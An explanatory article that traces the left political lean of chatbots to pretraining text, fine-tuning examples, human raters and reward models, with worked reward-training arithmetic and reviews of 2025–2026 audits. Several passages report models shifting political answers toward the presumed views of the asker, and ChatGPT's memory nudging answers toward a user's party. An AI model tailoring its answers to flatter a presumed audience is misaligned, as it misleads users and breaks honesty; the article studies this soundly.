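# Where the left lean of language models comes from: training text, human raters and reward models

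## How a chatbot is trained and how its political lean is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Further training turns such models into chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Researchers who asked these chatbots political questions have mostly found a left lean, a consistent tendency to give answers closer to left positions than to right ones, with left and right usually defined as in US politics. They disagree about its cause. It could come from the text the model first learned from, the people who judged its answers, the records of those judgements, or the reward models (programs that score answers) that developers train on those records. Each possible cause belongs to a particular stage of training.

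### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers feed the model web pages, books, code and other text, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. If the prompt is the opening of a socialist pamphlet or a conservative sermon, the model will tend to continue with the same politics. A base model's political lean is therefore the average lean of its continuations when the prompt does not already set a political direction.

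All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers supply prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The result is an assistant that responds to questions by answering them.

Developers then collect preference data. They show a rater one prompt and two candidate answers, ask which answer is better, and record the choice. The rater is usually a paid person but can be another model. Developers can use the resulting list of choices in two ways.

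In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it, the reward model is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. It therefore starts out with whatever that language model has already learned. Training looks for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, where r is an answer's score:

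P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted split among raters depends only on the gap between the two scores. The split is even when the scores are equal, and about 73% of raters are predicted to choose A when its score is 1 point higher.

The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because otherwise the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) draws out what this means for opinions: without the penalty, the model would express the majority view and ignore every other. With the usual penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

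tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β·r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.) "Base probability" is the probability under the reference model, which is the model as it was at the start of this stage. That model has usually been through SFT, so any lean in the example answers is already in it.

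Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference data without a separate reward model. The formula that gives tuned probabilities from rewards can be rearranged to give rewards from tuned probabilities. The reward of an answer is then (1/β) × log(tuned probability / base probability), plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on the winning and losing answers. The base model still matters, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers to which the base model gives very little probability.

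### A 60:40 preference, worked through

Suppose two answers to a political question are equally clear, accurate and polite, but one leans left and the other right, and raters prefer the left-leaning one 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.6 when the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 5, tuning multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by exp(5 × 0.41), which is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. If the base model splits 50:50, the tuned model gives the left-leaning answer about 88% of the time. If the base model already splits 60:40, the tuned model gives it about 92% of the time.

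| Base model's split, left to right | Left answers after tuning, β = 5 | Left answers after tuning, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 88% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 92% | 99% |
| 10:90 | 46% | 86% |

So when a mild majority of raters prefers one answer, the model can learn to give that answer almost every time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved this for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that penalties used in practice range from 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100, well above the 5 in the example. Even at a β of 10, a model trained on an 80:20 preference among raters gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

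These percentages are the theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates. Developers stop training long before reaching it, and the reward model estimates its scores from a limited and noisy set of comparisons. Real answers also differ in more than their politics.

The example does allow an exact statement of the question about causes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

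log odds of the left answer after tuning = log odds before tuning + β × reward gap

With a 60:40 base model and β = 5, the base model contributes 0.41 and the reward 2.03. A finished chatbot's lean therefore comes partly from the base model and partly from the reward, and a test of the chatbot measures only the total. A neutral base model with a left-leaning reward can give the same answers as a left-leaning base model with a neutral reward.

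A reward model's political lean can come from the raters, the answers they compared, or the language model from which developers built it. If the left-leaning answers in the data also happen to be more courteous, raters who care only about courtesy will still train the reward model to favour the left. The underlying language model matters because a reward model must score many answers unlike any that a rater saw, and those scores depend on associations from pretraining. This last source is plausible because Fulay and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that even reward models trained only on factual statements lean left.

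### Forced choices and open answers

Before anyone can trace a lean, someone has to measure it, and the two main methods do not always agree.

A forced-choice test is a political questionnaire that makes the model pick an option. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on economic and social questions. One is that national pride is foolish because nobody chooses where they are born. The model must rate each statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the answers add up to an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the format is practical because it gives consistent results that researchers can compare across millions of responses, whereas open-ended answers would cost too much to generate. It also cites earlier work in which different questionnaires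 put models on the same side.

Hardly anyone talks to a chatbot this way. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that models give substantively different answers when forced into the Political Compass format than when they can write freely. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that small changes in wording can also change the answers. Part of the difference between forced and free answers arises when the tester records only the model's likeliest answer. A model that puts 55% of its probability on "agree" and 45% on "disagree" will then agree every time, while in free text it might lay out both sides. A forced choice also leaves no room for declining to answer, though some chatbots decline anyway. When Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots,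 Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused.

Open-ended tests let the model write freely, which is closer to ordinary use, but a person or program then has to judge which way the text leans. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) took its questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, and used software to classify the stance of each answer. Other researchers use human readers or a second language model, but any of these judges can have a political lean too.

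With both methods, a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) showed with forced-choice tests in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. All six leaned left on all three. On the 500 most partisan poll questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added one phrase in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

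Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treat an unnamed asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When asked which answer the asker hoped to hear, the models chose the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time, even with no identity given. They mostly identified the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. The models that started furthest left also moved furthest right under the conservative prompt (a correlation of 0.80), and Törnberg and Schimmel read this as evidence against a fixed ideology. That inference is weaker, because there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has further to move if all of them end up at roughly the same conservative position. The basic result still stands, and it complicates the search for a cause, because some of what looks like a political preference may be a tendency to agree with an imagined questioner,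 which also has to come from training.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest test with human judges, run by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, whose average rating was indistinguishable from neutral. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second strongest.

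Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a rerun with models from late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was rated the most left-leaning, and only Google's Gemini had no noticeable left score. The agreement across parties makes it hard to attribute the result to Republican suspicion. But the study measures perception, and Hall concedes that people may find an inaccurate answer neutral or an accurate one biased.

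OpenAI's own test gave a different result, mostly because it measures something else. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice tests as too narrow. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from left-wing and angry to right-wing and angry. Its model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or opinions stated as the model's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, but most real conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little guide to those that do. The scores also measure the amount of bias, not its direction, although angry left-wing questions led to more biased answers than angry right-wing ones. Hall objects to using a company's model as the grader, and adds that in his team's data, models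 often rated slant differently from people.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tried role-play. They placed eight models in 20 unfolding scenarios, such as a union drive at work, and raised the pressure to take a side over four stages. Three judge models then scored the answers for ten values, five associated with the left and five with the right, and combined them on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok was the exception, with a mean of −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. (Elsewhere the paper prints −22.7 and −17.84 for Grok.)

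Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer as a check, and it scored +15.5, so zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Measured from +15.5, the seven models are about 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok is about 23 points to the right. The seven still lean left, but by less than their raw scores suggest. The study also compares a Qwen model that it labels "Base" with a later instruction-tuned version, and their mean scores are nearly equal (25.7 and 26.1). However, the "Base" model's name in the paper appears to belong to a release that had already gone through post-training, so the similar scores may not be evidence that the lean comes from pretraining.

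Other audits from 2026 also found a left lean, though not in every model. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a Washington Post finding that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini offered both sides. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several widely used models a questionnaire designed to match voters with candidates, and the models landed in the centre or to the left of it, according to *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

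Grok had moved further by October 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and required a single name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These shares exclude refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's answers. Such an extreme form of forced choice can turn a modest preference into a near-unanimous one, but it cannot by itself make two models choose opposite parties. Whatever causes the difference, Grok's answers show that a chatbot need not lean left.

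Convovo reached both models through the API, the channel that software developers use. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who argued that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The apps add hidden instructions, search tools and a memory of past conversations. The API is better for tracing a lean to its source because it leaves out some of what developers add after training, but it is worse for finding out what voters read.

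*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested the ChatGPT app instead. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 users in five states asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, with its memory switched on and off. Two judge models detected an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Törnberg and Schimmel provoked the same kind of accommodation, but this shift was a small fraction of the size of theirs.

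## Pretraining text, and the stage at which the lean appears

If part of a chatbot's left lean comes from its base model, there should be signs of it in both the text the model learned from and the answers it gives before any further training. Researchers have found that the text leans left, but most base models score close to the centre on political questionnaires. The dispute over causes is largely about how to interpret this mismatch.

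### Counting left and right in the training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the data behind its OLMo models, from the web pages used in pretraining to the preference pairs used in post-training. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) analyses the data for OLMo 2, and a 2026 revision switches to OLMo 3. The revision also covers two models with unrelated pretraining text, Pythia (trained on the Pile) and Falcon (trained on RefinedWeb).

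Dolma, the main pretraining collection for OLMo 2, takes up more than 22 terabytes, so the team worked from random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the collection. The samples included about 300,000 documents from Dolma and 200,000 from Dolmino, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection used at the end of pretraining. The team kept only English text and left out code.

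Language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral based on its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax", for example), its positions and its choice of issues. In the revision, two models labelled every document. If one chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document kept the partisan label.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. In the revised study, the ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining collections, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. The first version, which used OLMo 2's data and a different classifier, found a ratio of almost 12 to 1 in the SFT data, so the exact figures depend a lot on data and method. But political documents of either kind made up only 5.4% of the pretraining text on average and 2.46% of the post-training data.

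Post-training data is political less often than pretraining data but more one-sided when it is, and these two differences nearly cancel out. If the averages hold for each collection, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.3 to 2.4% of all documents in pretraining and 1.6 to 1.8% in post-training. Pretraining uses far more text, but post-training comes last, and counting documents cannot show which affects the finished model more.

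The counts also depend on the classifier's accuracy. The team tested it on US news articles that people with postgraduate degrees in fields such as political science had labelled by hand. One of the two models, Qwen3.5, recognised 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, often labelling the others neutral. Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. The same model also gave a partisan label to about 10% of the neutral articles. In a collection that is 95% neutral, even a much lower error rate could account for a large part of the 5.4% labelled political. The error rate there is probably much lower, because most neutral documents are about things like Python code or arithmetic, but the team's test on OLMo's own documents included no neutral ones, so it could not measure this.

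A second check looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents from left- or right-leaning outlets, 80 to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This is weak evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the team's list, or 79%, count as left-leaning. A collection that drew equally on every outlet would give nearly the same result.

Developers could add to the lean without meaning to by filtering for reputable sources. In OLMo 2's data, established news outlets supplied more of the left-leaning documents and blogs more of the right-leaning ones. The effect looks small, though. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 2.8 to 1 in Dolma and 3.1 to 1 in the more heavily filtered Dolmino.

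The post-training figures need more care. In the first version of the study, the team joined all the turns of a conversation into one document, so a document may be labeled left-leaning because of the user's question. Some of the political text also isn't ordinary partisan argument. The typical words of one common topic in the SFT data include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which sound like an assistant handling an offensive request.

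A bigger problem with the DPO figure is that Ceron and colleagues don't specify whether their DPO documents are winning answers, losing answers or both. DPO trains a model only on the difference between a winning answer and a losing one, so a pair in which both lean left equally teaches no lean. A ratio of 4.5 to 1 is therefore compatible with training that pushes the model left, right or in neither direction.

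### From the text to the model

The team compared models' stances with those in their training text on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. They measured the text's stances by counting documents that supported or opposed each policy, and the models' stances by using statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Of the documents that took a side on environmental protection, 80% in Dolma and 97% in the SFT data supported more of it. The correlation between a model's eight stances and those of its training text averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset.

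Five of the seven pairs come from OLMo 3, the only family in the study with data for every stage. With just eight issues, the confidence intervals are also wide. For the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma, the correlation is 0.92, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, it is 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to the model's many invalid answers.

Even a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence that the model learned its particular opinions from the text, though it confirms that the two lean the same way. The left-wing answer is to support the policy on four of the issues and to oppose it on the other four, so any left-leaning model will correlate strongly with any left-leaning text. Using the study's counts for Dolma, an imaginary model that gave the left-wing answer on every issue with equal force would have a correlation of 0.93 with the text, about the same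 as OLMo's.

The correlation also cannot identify which stage of training is responsible. The pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match text it had never seen almost as well as its own training text. Correlation also ignores the size of a lean, so a faint lean and a strong one can both score 0.9. Ceron and colleagues argue that the match between data and model is already in place after pretraining, and rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 with supervised fine-tuning. That is true of the lean's direction, but the lean could have become several times stronger during fine-tuning without changing the correlation.

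The OLMo 3 base model's answers lean in the same direction as the tuned versions' on all eight issues, and its stance is statistically significant on six. For this family at least, some left lean exists before post-training.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, looked at individual controversies instead. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, that political scientists had already surveyed the public about. For each case, they searched five pretraining collections by keyword and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight chatbots for their view 30 times per case. The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the views in Dolma, the text they were trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the models showed no significant correlation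 with public opinion.

This is a better test of learned opinions, because a model can't score well just by leaning left. Support for the court is the conservative position in some cases and the liberal one in others, and the text differs from case to case. However, GPT-4o also matched Dolma, and OpenAI has not disclosed that model's training data. The models may reflect the web in general, or something else that web text and chatbots share.

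Xu and colleagues also compared OLMo with its post-training data and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence that post-training matters little, because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.63 to be significant, so the test could have missed a link as strong as the one with Dolma. A model can also learn a general way of answering political questions from text that never mentions a court case, and this test would not detect that.

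### Base models and tuned models

Older research disagreed about how much post-training changes a model's politics. Xu and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. Feng and colleagues found only a small shift, but Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences express stronger political views. More recent comparisons of base models with their tuned versions have mostly found a large shift.

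*Only a Little to the Left* compared base and tuned models in the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The base models all scored around zero, and the tuned versions were clearly to the left in every family. No model of either kind was clearly on the right. GPT-4, also a tuned model, was close to the centre, so post-training does not have to produce a strong lean.

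Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the shift in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* using the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters. They gave the survey's policy questions to the base and tuned versions of three models, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, and kept each model's most frequent answer to each. They then placed the models on a scale derived from the voters' answers, where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022 and −2.53 in 2024.

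| Model | Conservative answers, base (2022) | Conservative answers, tuned (2022) | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

(Falcon's base figure should probably be 41%, since the 37% seems to count five unanswered questions in the total.)

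After tuning, all three models scored about −2.75 on the 2022 survey, close to the average for strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean, and that it does not come mainly from pretraining.

The figures for Qwen support this, but Llama is different. The Llama base model already gave the liberal answer to 74% of the questions and scored −1.73, between the average weak and strong Democrat. Measured in log odds, so that the contributions of the two stages can be added, about two thirds of the tuned Llama's distance from an even split was there before tuning, compared with 12% for Qwen. An even split is not necessarily neutral, because the median voter is also nearer to the strong Democrats than to the strong Republicans on these questions. Still, two models can end up with the same lean after very different contributions from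 pretraining.

The team adds that tuning makes a model's positions more consistent as well as more liberal. They measure consistency by the variance of the answers, scoring a conservative answer as +1 and a liberal one as −1. This variance equals 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of conservative answers, so a model that becomes more one-sided must also become more "consistent". The second finding therefore restates the first.

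Comparisons of this kind cannot show whether the shift during post-training came from the example answers, the raters, the reward model or all three.

### What a centrist score can hide

All these comparisons face the objection that base models are bad at taking questionnaires. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. The chatbots mostly leaned left. The base models scored near the centre, but their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a fake model that picked its answers at random.

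On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Even the valid ones were hard to interpret. Rozado's automatic classifier agreed with his own reading on 93% of the chatbots' answers but only 56% of the base models'. He therefore called the base-model results inconclusive. Pretraining might have given the models a left lean that shows only once they can answer coherently, even if the tuning itself is politically neutral.

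Teaching a base model to answer questions properly could make it appear to shift left, even if political content in the tuning data has no effect. Suppose the model would choose the left-leaning answer 75% of the time if it understood the task, but answers at random on 80% of the questions. Its observed share of left-leaning answers is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75%, or 55%, which looks centrist. Training that only teaches it to answer properly would raise the share to 75%, which is 20 points higher than before.

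The data from Aldahoul and colleagues put a limit on this effect. When they reversed the order of the options, more than 85% of each base model's answers stayed the same. Random answers would match only half the time, so at most about 30% of the answers can have been random. If that many are removed from Qwen's results, split evenly between left and right, the remaining answers are still 44% conservative, compared with 20% after tuning, so random answering cannot explain Qwen's shift. For Llama, the same correction brings the base model down to 16% conservative, slightly below the tuned model's 17%, so in that one case tuning may only have revealed a lean that was already there.

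Some bad answers are systematic, however. A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose the first option on every question, and the team had to exclude it. A model could also consistently agree with whatever it reads. *Only a Little to the Left* subtracts agreement with left-wing statements from agreement with right-wing ones, so such a model would score exactly zero. The prompt's wording can also change the score. In the same study, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". An average near zero over such answers is poor evidence of neutrality.

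A deeper difficulty, which better prompts may not solve, is that a base model continues text written by many people. Aldahoul and colleagues normally ask a model to pretend to be a US voter. A base model that is good at predicting US voters should give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, because voters do. Its centrist score would then be an accurate forecast of the electorate but weak evidence about the average lean of its training text. Post-training gives a chatbot the character of a helpful assistant, but the views the model associates with such an assistant could still come from pretraining.

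Base models are better tested with free text than with questionnaires. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had base models and chatbots write policy recommendations and comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He compared the models' phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini label the politics of the recommendations and the sentiment of the comments. The base models leaned left on all three measures, though much less than the chatbots. On three questionnaires, the same base models scored close to the centre.

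This is some of the best evidence that a model can lean politically even when its questionnaire score is centrist, but the lean is mild and could come partly from how it was measured. Rozado notes that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". The sentiment scores don't depend on those phrases, but they do depend on another language model's ratings. He also warns that the base models' text was often incoherent, which would make any lean look weaker than it is.

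Post-training can create a lean by itself. In a 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens (words or parts of words) of right-leaning text, including articles from *National Review*, and the model moved to the right. A similar amount of left-leaning text moved another copy to the left. But he chose the data for its politics, which ordinary developers presumably do not. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would need to give identical post-training to models that differ only in their pretraining text. Xu and colleagues note that experiments on initial pretraining are very expensive. Most researchers who want to test the effect of training text have instead taken an already pretrained model and trained it on more text.

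## Human raters and the preference data they produce

Post-training moves most of the tested models to the left, so the people who judge answers at that stage are an obvious possible cause. For this explanation to hold, the raters must lean left as a group, their politics must affect which answers they prefer, their combined choices must make the preference data lean left, and training must transfer that lean to the model. There is good evidence for the last step but little for the other three, partly because developers have published so little about the people they hire.

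### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives one of the fullest descriptions of human raters. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 89% had a degree. The survey asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics. US party labels might not have been very informative anyway, since so few respondents were American.

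OpenAI had also screened candidates for the rating work by asking them to flag sensitive text, including political content, and to rank answers by quality. It favoured those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Raters chosen this way will share some of the researchers' judgements, whatever their backgrounds.

Anthropic's raters were based in the US. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 crowdworkers who tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. About two thirds of the 115 who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the national share. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that 71% of 28 specially selected workers had degrees. Neither paper reports the workers' politics, but American graduates lean Democratic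 on average, so the pool may have leaned left. However, about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the red-teaming data, and the survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not link anyone's background to their ratings.

Google's *LaMDA* (2022) gives its crowdworkers' gender, age and ethnicity but, again, not their politics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI described its labellers as more likely to be White and American. Two years later, just over half of those who answered the InstructGPT survey were Southeast Asian. Companies disclose little about the raters of 2026, and if a pool can change that much in two years, figures from 2022 are a poor guide to them.

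Better evidence comes from researchers who recruited raters themselves. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They aimed for political balance, but 54% of the sample was on the liberal side, 27% in the centre and 19% on the conservative side. The sample included 281 Democrats and 193 Republicans. Developers who recruit from similar sites without aiming for balance probably get left-leaning pools too.

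### Whether politics changes the ratings

People with different politics judge political text differently. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent each labelled every comment as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 between Democrats and independents and 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans. That gap is small compared with the disagreement in every pairing. Because each comment had only one rater from each group, the study cannot show how often two Democrats would have disagreed.

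Participants in Ali and colleagues' study rated chatbot answers, which is closer to what developers' raters do. Each person scored five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. All the prompts were about gender. Conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher score for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three qualities.

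Even the differences that did appear might not affect preference data, because someone who scores every answer a little higher still prefers the same one of any two. The analysis tested whether conservatives gave higher scores, not whether they ranked the answers differently. Raters also disagreed a lot within each group. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

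Some of this disagreement may not reflect opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and make one up because they have to give an answer. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. In PRISM, one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and in 29% of cases the same person's ratings of the two versions were more than 15 points apart.

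Purely random answers would weaken a political lean in the data but could not create one. If a third of all choices were coin flips, a true 60:40 preference would appear as about 57:43. But the inconsistency in PluriHarms was not purely random. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This could produce a political lean if those raters were mostly on one political side, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that ideology and demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency. Both datasets also use numerical scores rather than choices between two concrete answers, which the team accepts can be a more direct task.

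Raters' politics may also have few chances to affect their ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, only 7.7% of the labelled prompts for training the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement.

Still, a small effect could be enough to make a model lean left. Suppose a pool of raters has the same ratio of Democrats to Republicans as Ali and colleagues' sample, about 59 to 41, and each side prefers its own side's answer 60% of the time. The pool as a whole then prefers the left-leaning answer about 52% of the time. Suppose also that the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, which multiplies the reward gap by 10. In theory, a neutral base model would then give the left-leaning answer 68% of the time after training.

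### From ratings to a tuned model

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested whether training carries a group's opinions into a model. They used Americans' answers to Pew polls to build 28,170 preference pairs for Democrats and the same number for Republicans. In each pair, the preferred reply argued for the party's most common answer and the other reply argued for a different one. A language model wrote the replies, and no human rater compared them.

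The team did the same for 11 other groups, defined by traits such as income and gender, and trained four models on each group's pairs with DPO. They then tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, the models picked a given group's answer 29% of the time. Afterwards, they picked the answer of the group they were trained on 41% of the time and another group's 28%. The difference was largest for the two parties.

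The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training on Democrats' answers improved their match with Democrats more than training on the same amount of Republican data improved their match with Republicans. The gap roughly doubled. But every pair in this experiment is about a contested question, which makes the data a much stronger political signal than ordinary preference data.

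Ali and colleagues used ratings more like those that developers collect. They tuned seven models with DPO, once on liberals' ratings and once on an equal number from conservatives, and had GPT-4o mini score the results. The models tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than those tuned on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). Toxicity did not differ significantly (p = 0.50).

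This shows that raters' politics can affect a model, but not that they shift it left or right. All the prompts were about gender, and the team did not measure political lean. An answer can be more emotionally aware without being more left-wing.

The grader, GPT-4o mini, may also have contributed to the difference. When Pofcher and colleagues had it label their YouTube comments, it matched the Democrats' labels 60% of the time and the Republicans' 55%. If its scores for emotional awareness are also closer to liberals' ratings, it would favour the models tuned on those ratings. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which is not enough to rule out a bias of 5 points.

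The way a developer combines ratings also affects the model. In the same study, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when the team kept only the majority verdict. A majority vote discards the minority's view on each answer, so the same raters can produce quite different training data depending on how their ratings are combined.

### Instructions, candidate answers and AI judges

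Raters' choices depend on their instructions and the answers they are given to compare, as well as on their own views.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but the instructions for the final evaluations told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Under those instructions, a harmless answer treats people with respect and does not denigrate members of certain groups. A conservative who follows this rule will mark down many of the same answers as a progressive. If a model's right-leaning answers break the rule more often than its left-leaning ones, training on the ratings will push the model left whatever the raters believe. The rule may have had less influence on OpenAI's model than on its test results, because helpfulness came first in the training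 labels.

Anthropic gave its red-teamers much more freedom, deliberately leaving "harmful" undefined and relying on their judgement. Raters' personal politics can have more effect on their ratings when they also have to decide what the question means.

The answers that raters choose between can limit how much the raters' politics and instructions affect the data. If both answers lean left, a conservative rater can only pick the one that leans less. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that 21 leading models showed much less variety in their preferences than people in five countries. To get more varied answers for their own study, Ali and colleagues told a model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others with a focus on empathy or equality. Their raters may therefore have seen sharper contrasts than developers' raters usually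 do.

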